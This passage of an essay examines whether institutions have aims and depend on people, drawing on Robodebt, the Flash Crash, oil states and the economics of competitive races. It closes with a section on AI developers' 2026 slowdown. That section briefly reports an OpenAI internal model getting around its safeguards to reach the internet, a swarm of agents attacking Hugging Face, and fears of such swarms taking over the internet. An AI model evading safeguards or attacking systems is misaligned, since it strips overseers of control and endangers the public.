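List's 2021 paper mainly compares group agents with AI. He counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. For example, a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some will go to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require a brain, so List thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". On this view, a company is a special case of artificial intelligence, built out of people and rules.

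Even a thermostat meets these conditions if we read them loosely, since its sensor represents the temperature, its setting is a goal and its switch acts on both. But we can explain a thermostat perfectly well by its wiring, whereas we can often predict a company or an advanced AI system much better by asking what it is trying to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction of this kind the test of agency. List treats it only as good evidence, so he allows that something could look like an agent without being one.

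List also notes that a company is made of people, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to be the way it is. Without the theorem, someone might well think that a company's views were just its members' views added up. Nobody would think this about a program and its programmers, so the case for treating an AI system as a separate agent doesn't need a theorem, but it does need evidence that the system has goals, which the theorem couldn't supply.

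In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks the company itself should have borne responsibility, and that some AI systems might one day do so. Until then, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if it can reason morally or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, replies that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

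### Beer's maxim

The ferry company may have been an agent, but drowning its passengers was not one of its aims. This is a problem for a popular shortcut, the management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports his view that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions, and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do. According to the encyclopedia article *Stafford Beer*, he said the maxim "stands for bald fact" and thought it a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions.

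Some of his admirers go further. *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that an institution's results are "precisely what it was designed to do", whether we like them or not. In 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a blog post, then answered his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title uses the maxim's initials. One of his examples is a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients, which by the maxim is its purpose. Alexander expects that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more. If the rate were about to reach 70 per cent and someone proposed bringing it back to 66 by getting a good doctor to start drinking again, the hospital would dismiss that person. Both reactions are what we would expect if the hospital's goal were to cure as many patients as possible, rather than two-thirds of them.

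An institution can have a purpose even if it constantly fails to achieve it. Alexander mentions Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who assumes that the service is trying to keep them out will expect it to question staff and intercept messages, while someone who rules out this purpose because of the failures would have no idea what to expect.

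The maxim works better for a civil service that promises rapid change and never delivers it. Aashish Reddy, who defended the maxim as an often useful rule of thumb in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, had pointed out to Alexander that such an organisation rewards caution and slowness. A reformer who believes the promise will keep sending officials bolder ideas, while one who follows Beer will look at how officials win promotion. Alexander answers that we can put this in ordinary words by saying that the goal is rapid change but the incentives prevent it. This seems too generous to the civil service. If officials turn down every easy way to speed up their work, they fail the test that Alexander's own hospital passes, and it is hard to see how rapid change is still their goal.

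So the maxim is sound if "what it does" covers how a system responds when circumstances change. It goes wrong when people infer a purpose from results alone, because results also depend on how hard the task is and who is working against it. Every system also has many results. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, so a critic can pick the result he dislikes most and call it the purpose. Alexander thinks most people use the maxim this way. His readers offered about half a dozen interpretations of it, including some that had nothing to do with anyone's intentions.

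One reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would switch if it could get the good result without the bad one. The bus company presumably would, if clean buses cost the same. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the board, staff and donors would agree to the change but the chief executive wouldn't, so it is unclear what "the charity" would do.

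List and Pettit's work suggests that the charity would switch if its rules let the board decide and the executive has to accept the decision. If everything the charity does is a new bargain among factions, there may be no answer to whether it would switch, and we should talk about the factions' aims instead. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out a common aim, since the three judges disagree and the court still gives a verdict.

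### Why a market is different

A firm or a state has a procedure that lets some people commit the whole organisation to a plan. A board can compare two plans, choose one and order the departments to carry it out. In a market, bakers and millers each compare their own plans, and nobody chooses for all of them. The company that runs a stock exchange can suspend trading, but it doesn't set share prices.

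The contrast is less sharp inside a large firm. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes the economist Masahiko Aoki's model, in which a firm is a set of linked games. Each department responds to its own situation and to the other departments, and together they turn market signals into coordinated action. Some of what a firm does could therefore come about much as a price does, without anyone deciding on the overall result. The firm still differs from a market if its board can notice such a result and overrule it. If the board never does so, that is evidence that the firm has less of an aim than readers of its annual report would think.

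People often ascribe a purpose to a collection of actors that has no such procedure. Alexander's example is homelessness in San Francisco, where some groups try to build shelters and others oppose the policing that moves people into them. He thinks their efforts largely cancel out. Each group does what it says it does, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one system that aims to preserve homelessness. Two states in a nuclear arms race likewise have no joint aim, though each has its own.

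### Telling an aim from a tendency

A system with a tendency produces the same result again and again, while one with an aim also changes what it does when its usual method stops working. Suppose parliament bans the invented tax office's usual audits, and receipts fall. If the office aims at revenue, we should see it try reminders or closer checks on employers' reports, and drop whatever doesn't help.

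This test is not enough by itself, because if you dam the outlet of a pond, the water will also find another way out. But water never runs uphill to reach a lower valley beyond, whereas the office may take its best clerks off collection for six months of training, accepting lower receipts now for higher ones later. The office also acts on its information, even when it is wrong. If it accepts a false report that bakers are evading tax, it will audit bakers.

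Such behaviour shows that somebody in the office is pursuing revenue, but that might just be an ambitious manager. An investigator could check whether this continues under new managers whose careers don't depend on receipts. The best evidence would be a decision that the members oppose but carry out because it follows from what the organisation has already accepted, as with the employees' sacrifice.

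By these standards, markets, arms races and the forty-year tax code have tendencies but no aims. The same is true of Luhmann's economy, which has a code but no preferences. Hospitals, firms and functioning states do have aims. If one person decides everything, the organisation's aims are that person's, as the aims of Justi's state-machine were the prince's. An organisation has aims of its own in a stronger sense if it keeps to a rule or an earlier commitment when most of its members would decide otherwise. Courts and companies sometimes do this, usually to serve purposes that people gave them and can still change.

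Winner's example of NASA after the moon landings is harder to classify, because the contractors also wanted to keep the aerospace team together. One test would have been to offer NASA a cheaper way to explore space without that team. If NASA had refused, that would have shown that exploration was not its main aim. If new managers with no ties to the contractors had also refused, it would be reasonable to say that keeping the team together had become one of NASA's own aims.

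## How far institutions can run without people

An organisation may have aims of its own and still need people to pursue them. Trade unions can test how much an organisation depends on its employees through a *work-to-rule*, in which employees turn up as usual but follow every written rule exactly and do nothing outside their job descriptions. Output usually drops sharply, which suggests that the written rules alone don't keep the organisation running.

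### What the rule book leaves out

Suppose the manual in the invented tax office tells clerks to phone the employer before they approve a return, but they phone only when the figures look odd. Each of the 20 clerks approves a return every 10 minutes, or 45 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If they start phoning every employer, and each call adds 10 minutes, the office's output falls from 900 returns a day to 450, and the minister can hardly discipline them because they are following the manual.

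In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how taxi drivers in Paris have jammed the city's traffic by following the highway code to the letter. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy machinery, workers dropped the quicker procedures they had worked out themselves and went back to the ones the engineers had specified. Scott concludes that formal organisation depends on informal practices that it doesn't describe and couldn't create. He calls the knowledge behind these practices *metis*, a Greek word for practical cunning. For example, a captain who has crossed oceans still hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows how the currents and sandbanks there behave.

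A work-to-rule is less conclusive than it looks, because workers in a dispute choose the most obstructive reading of the rules. The slowdown therefore reflects lost goodwill as well as gaps in the manual. Scott's argument also shows only that practical knowledge isn't in the rule book, not that it has to be in a person. Software trained on thousands of old files might learn in which cases clerks used to phone, even if nobody had written that down. People would be harder to replace in work where they have to keep learning because sandbanks move or tax dodgers change their methods.

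Some decisions would still require judgement even if the people making them knew more. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy. A police officer can't arrest everyone who breaks a law. A caseworker with twice as many clients as she can see properly has to decide who gets her time. Lawmakers often want her both to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's situation, and they leave her to work out how. A longer manual wouldn't end this discretion, because somebody would still have to decide which rule fits each person.

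Lipsky thought front-line staff sometimes used their discretion badly. Some cope with the workload by favouring easy clients, sorting people by stereotype or making them wait until they give up. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to want staff to have less discretion, besides saving on staff costs.

### Robodebt

Australia took much of this discretion away from its welfare staff. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, a system that ran from 2015, which Australians called Robodebt, compared the fortnightly income that recipients had reported with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice. Before that, staff had usually investigated such mismatches before claiming a debt.

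According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11, and relied heavily on *income averaging*. The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the year because the total didn't show when they had earned it.

Suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100. A student works for 13 fortnights at 1,000 dollars each and claims nothing, then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and receives the full benefit. Her annual income of 13,000 dollars averages 500 a fortnight, and someone who earned that much every fortnight should get only 300 dollars in benefit. Averaging therefore makes it look as if she was overpaid 200 dollars in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or 2,600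 dollars in all, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The same method gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage.

Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for that inquiry, estimates that robodebt raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors.

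The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The department carried on, and the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

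That commission, which began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", as the broadcaster SBS reported. Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its illegality, and recommended that the authorities investigate some of them for criminal offences. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, says that ministers dismissed or ignored warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. Those ministers' political opponents issued the statement, but the commission's findings against officials are consistent with it.

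Robodebt's operators knew about the problem and kept the scheme going, so it is poor evidence that a machine escaped its operators. It also doesn't show that only people can assess benefits. A program with fortnightly payroll records could have avoided most of the false debts, and clerks told to average incomes would have produced the same ones more slowly. The scheme lacked somebody who would listen to the student's explanation and could cancel her debt. The department kept operating for a strikingly long time without such a person, despite its bad judgement, because recipients bore the losses until courts and lawyers made the government bear them.

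### The Flash Crash

Robodebt took years to stop, whereas in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the fall to one firm that was trying to protect itself against losses by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index.

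The firm gave the job to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was instructed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The flaw in this rule is that heavy trading doesn't always mean plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose own programs hold contracts only briefly, bought at first, then sold, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding new buyers. If they turned 20,000 contracts of real trading into a volume of 40,000, the program would sell 3,600 contracts in the next minute instead of 1,800.

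Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash?* (2010) quotes the report's figures for the minutes up to 2:45 p.m. The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly 1.9 billion dollars. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net total of more than 80,000, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. The original program went on selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

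CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and so led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. People had decided in advance when the safeguard should act, so nobody on the exchange floor had to notice the danger and trigger it. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to reconsider anything, so other programs probably did much of the buying that followed.

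The market still needed people afterwards. Some shares had changed hands for a penny, because dealers who must always quote a price had entered absurd ones as placeholders. CME Group asked for an end to such quotes and for uniform standards for cancelling clearly mistaken trades. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and traders have to accept the decision even when it costs them money.

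The official explanation was also incomplete. The regulators' staff had found no manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists disagree about how much his orders mattered, but the selling program made the crash worse while following its instruction exactly.

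### Governments that do not need taxes

A government that sells oil can do without most of its citizens' taxes for decades, far longer than the few minutes an exchange can do without traders' attention. This makes oil states a useful test of the theory that institutions serve people because they need them. Scholars call a government that relies largely on payments from abroad a *rentier state*, and many have argued that such governments can ignore their citizens.

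Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of national income five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and how democratic the country had been before. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That is roughly what the theory predicts, because farming employs many more people and brings the government less money directly.

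Ross's evidence that taxes were the reason is weaker. When he took account of how much revenue came from taxes on incomes, profits and goods, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. He found some support for other explanations too, such as higher military spending. According to a footnote, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used *fixed effects*, a method that compares each country with itself over time and so removes permanent differences such as colonial history.

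Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on the problem that oil might seem to make countries less democratic when they were already so for some other lasting reason. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed individual countries as their resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, more resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only 8 and with more democracy in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26. Their main statistical model, which covers 163 countries up to 2006, also gave no sign that oil harms democracy.

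Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data. They objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil went further. They also thought the analysis covered too long a period to show an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

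The timing fits the theory well, since oil should matter only once the government gets the money. The size of the effect is much less certain. When Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, they estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they date it to 1984, the estimated drop is 4.7 points. They admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

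Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think any such effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico did so later. Ross had anticipated part of this objection. When he controlled for the peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but didn't vanish. In his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, he claims more narrowly that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. Andersen and Ross add that, according to other studies, it has no average effect on existing democracies. This would explain why Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one.

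A democracy score also doesn't measure how well a government treats people. Some oil-rich rulers pay for generous schools and hospitals, partly to keep the public quiet. Local government in Colombia provides better evidence on services, since municipalities there receive both property tax and oil royalties. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, used two changes in revenue that mayors could hardly influence. The national geography institute periodically revalued property, which raised local tax revenue, and the world oil price moved royalties up or down.

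Extra property tax improved school enrolment and water quality. Its effects on services were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount in royalties, which achieved almost nothing even though the law reserved them for these services. The abstract of a later version, listed by SUFE, a university in Shanghai, says only that tax revenue has a larger effect. Royalties did make mayors more likely to be prosecuted, found guilty and removed from office. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) examines a 2012 reform that redistributed royalties. Municipalities that lost royalties worked harder to collect taxes, and those that gained royalties collected less.

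These results support a modest form of the theory. A government that needs its citizens' money less tends to serve them worse, or at least to stay undemocratic for longer, but elections and courts that already work can prevent this. Oil states are only a partial test, because their rulers can manage without taxpayers but still need soldiers, police and clerks.

### What labour's share can tell us

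If the economy as a whole were coming to depend less on people, we might expect labour's share of income to fall, and in the United States it has. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, compared with an average of about 64 per cent from 1947 to 2000. This series covers only businesses outside farming, so it differs from the figure of about 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. The worldwide fall is smaller. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour received 52.4 per cent of global income, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004.

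Economists disagree about how much of the decline in labour's share of American income is real, partly because self-employed income is hard to classify. A self-employed plumber earns part of her income from her work and part as a return on her van, but her accounts don't separate the two. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 55 goes to employees, 35 to owners of capital and 10 to the self-employed. Labour's share is 55 per cent if we count none of the 10 as labour income and 65 per cent if we count all of it. If we divide the 10 in the same proportion as the rest of the country's income, the share is about 61 per cent. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the headline figure to the way statisticians treat self-employed income.

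Wear and tear also affects the employees' share. If 15 of the 100 goes to replacing worn-out machines and outdated software, only 85 is left to spend, and the employees' 55 is 65 per cent of that. Firms now invest more in software, which dates quickly, so employees' share of total income can fall while their share of spendable income hardly changes. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, trace the whole American decline to a change in accounting, under which statisticians count spending on software and research as investment.

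Even a real fall in labour's share would not show that firms need people less, because weaker unions, cheap imports or a few dominant companies could also reduce it while everyone remained at work. The 2025 figure is also too early to capture much work by AI agents. But it does show that businesses still pay more than half of what they produce to their workers, which they would hardly do if they could manage without them.

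### Labour, judgement and consent

Most large institutions can already replace people one at a time, but that is very different from running without any. Which people an institution could lose depends on what it needs them for.

Factories, hospitals and armies need a lot of labour. A futures exchange needs very little from minute to minute, and an oil ministry can bring in most of a country's revenue with a small workforce. Institutions depend on people in several ways, and dependence on their labour is the easiest to measure and the one employers have the clearest reason to reduce.

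Welfare agencies, schools, police forces and courts depend on judgement because their rules don't fit everyone. But they need it mainly to work well, and Robodebt shows that an agency can work badly for years. A factory is less able to ignore poor judgement, because its customers return faulty machines. A public agency may face no such pressure unless the people it harms can vote, sue or complain to someone with power over it.

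Markets, tax systems and elected governments depend most on consent, in the weak sense that people go along with them. Traders accept the exchange's decision about which sales to cancel. Taxpayers fill in their returns, though no tax office could force all of them to. People may go along out of fear or ignorance as much as approval, and many who received Robodebt notices probably paid because they didn't know they could object. Oil money helps a ruler buy compliance or pay for repression, but he still needs soldiers who consent to carry out the repression.

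## Whether anyone can steer or stop the process

Soldiers who refuse to fire can stop a ruler from doing one thing, but they can't choose what he does instead. The ruler may not have much choice either. Ministers and executives often say that they would change course if they could, but that rivals would overtake them. Sometimes this is an excuse, but competition is also the best explanation anyone has offered for how people could lose control of a process they carry out themselves. Ellul's argument depends on people caring only about efficiency. Under competition, people can still care about other things, but those who act on values that raise their costs end up with a smaller share of the market.

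### How competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He thought scholars used the term mostly to dismiss one another's work, and he wanted to identify a version that could be true. In his version, which he called *military-economic adaptationism*, firms and states adopt technologies, laws and habits for various reasons, and some of these choices make them richer or stronger. Rich firms expand and strong states intimidate their neighbours, so others copy them or lose ground. After enough rounds of this, most surviving arrangements are competitive, even if nobody chose them for that reason.

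From the 1630s Japan's rulers kept out nearly all foreigners, and gunmaking dwindled. The policy lasted for two centuries, while no stronger power had much reason to interfere. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, and within a few decades a new government had built railways, arms factories and a conscript army. The rulers' aims best explain Japan as it was in 1750, but foreign competition explains more about the whole period from 1600 to 1900.

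Dafoe drew a similar lesson about scale, which helps to reconcile him with Noble. The US Air Force could pay for an expensive way of automating machine tools for years, so the preferences of officers and managers mattered a great deal to that one technology. Such preferences explain much less about why every large country industrialised. But this reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a costly practice survives, a supporter can say that competition needs more time to eliminate it.

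Dotson (2015) links the belief that a technology is unavoidable to the constraints people live under, so an executive's statement that she has no choice is weak evidence by itself. We would want to know what she would lose by acting differently, and how soon.

### Alexander's fish farms

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known popular account of the same mechanism. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The essay describes the *multipolar trap*, in which competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they all value. Once one gives it up, the others have to follow or lose.

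In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, they all earn $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, they earn nothing again. *Notes on Moloch (ancient god of child sacrifice)*, a reader's summary, describes the usual result as the same relative status for everyone but worse absolute status. Marx's mill owners, who had to reinvest or fall behind, were in a similar position.

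Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Even completely selfish farmers might solve the problem, because Steve's waste costs the other 999 farmers $999 a month between them, so they could pay for his filter and still be better off. But every farmer would then have a reason to switch off his own filter and wait for an offer. A fine of more than $300 for running without a filter avoids this problem if somebody can detect the waste and collect the money.

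Alexander doubted that such a rule could hold everywhere. He considered authoritarian government as a solution, but thought a society that restrained itself would lose to foreign rivals that didn't. He hoped instead for what he called a Gardener, a power strong enough to put human values above all competition. His conclusion follows only if nothing short of a supreme ruler can impose the same burden on everyone.

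### How fast the careful lose ground

Suppose some firms employ a person who can hear a complaint and reverse a decision, the kind of person Robodebt's victims badly needed. These firms start with 90 per cent of the market, but the practice slows their growth to 2 per cent a year, while their rivals grow at 7 per cent. With continuous compounding, the careful firms' share of the market after t years is 9 / (9 + e^(0.05t)).

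| Cost of the practice compared with rivals | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points of growth a year | 42% | 6% |
| 1 point of growth a year | 85% | 77% |
| None, because a rule imposes the same cost on everyone | 90% | 90% |

At 5 points, the careful firms lose their majority after about 44 years, even though no manager has changed her mind about the practice. They keep growing, and after a century they are more than seven times their original size, but most customers now deal with firms where nobody can reverse a decision.

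A rule that puts the same 5-point burden on the other firms keeps the careful firms' share at 90 per cent. Even a rule that rivals can partly evade helps a lot. If they evade a fifth of the burden, the gap is only 1 point and the careful firms still have 77 per cent after a century. The rule is easiest to pass early, while most of the industry still follows the practice and would gain from binding the rest.

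The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same for a century, which is rare, that customers and good employees don't prefer the careful firms, and that nobody finds a cheaper way to handle complaints. The decline would be slower if these assumptions were wrong. If customers and good employees do prefer the careful firms, for example, the practice may cost much less than 5 points or even pay for itself. On the other hand, the model leaves out imitation. Managers who see their rivals pulling ahead will probably drop the practice long before they lose most of the market. The model also treats the rule as coming from outside, but firms that profit from having no rule will spend money to prevent one.

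### Refrigerators and embryos

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of a rule that imposed the same cost on rivals. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Chemists had warned since 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. A company that gave up CFCs alone would have lost its customers to competitors. The largest producer, DuPont, had resisted limits but supported international ones in 1986. It was working on substitutes, which would sell much better if everyone had to stop using CFCs.

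The treaty's members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could not stay out and take over the business that others gave up. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the controlled gases has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. This happened without a Gardener, which counts against Alexander's view that only a supreme power can escape such a trap.

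The limits on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit, have held with much weaker enforcement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly allowed them.

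Restraint on editing human embryos is weaker evidence that people can resist competition, because there has been little competition so far. Parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead, and any advantage to a country from edited children would take decades to appear. Some American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025. If the procedure became safe and profitable, whether people still held back would be a much better test.

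### A treaty without inspectors

Restraint failed with Soviet biological weapons. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then built a larger programme behind a civilian organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the programme, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

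Violations of the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect than violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, because the banned gases end up in air that anyone can sample, while a laboratory can make anthrax in secret. The motives for cheating also differed. A CFC smuggler could earn some money, but a state that feared for its survival might do almost anything for a secret weapon. Yet the United States did not restart its programme, although it suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating. It had nuclear weapons and could safely fall behind in biological ones. Restraint can therefore survive without a working rule if those who practise it have enough of a lead in something else.

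### What the AI companies did in 2026

AI developers face nearly all these difficulties at once. They are close rivals, much of their work is secret, and the winner may gain a great deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Selection would lead us to expect this, since the company kept its restraint only for times when it could pause without falling behind.

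By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

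*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They agreed less than this suggests. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so withholding it would do little to slow the race.

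OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

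On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, from November to at least January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted to slow down and asked for laws to make everyone do so.

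### How much six weeks costs

According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by 13 weeks and its rivals didn't slow down, two such delays would cut its lead to one week, and a third would put it behind. According to the same story, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

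The true cost is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. The company's shares also rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is poor evidence that investors like caution. Still, it gives little reason to think investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

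Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make later models more capable. If it trains one every six months, it will do this research without its newest model about 8 per cent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between a third and a half. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company may be willing to wait when its rivals have to wait too.

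Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the model, recruitment offsets some of the 5 points. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI to stay influential, which encourages others to race.

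Employees can also push in the other direction, because the companies still need them, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. The employees' public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slower pace. One person quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier* thought the letter's language was too mild. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40 per cent, and thought avoiding that was a more pressing reason to act than realising AI's potential.

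### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a training run has stopped. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors as a business risk. The blogger believes there was some delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. He doubts it was much of a sacrifice, because the products that currently earn money came out on schedule.

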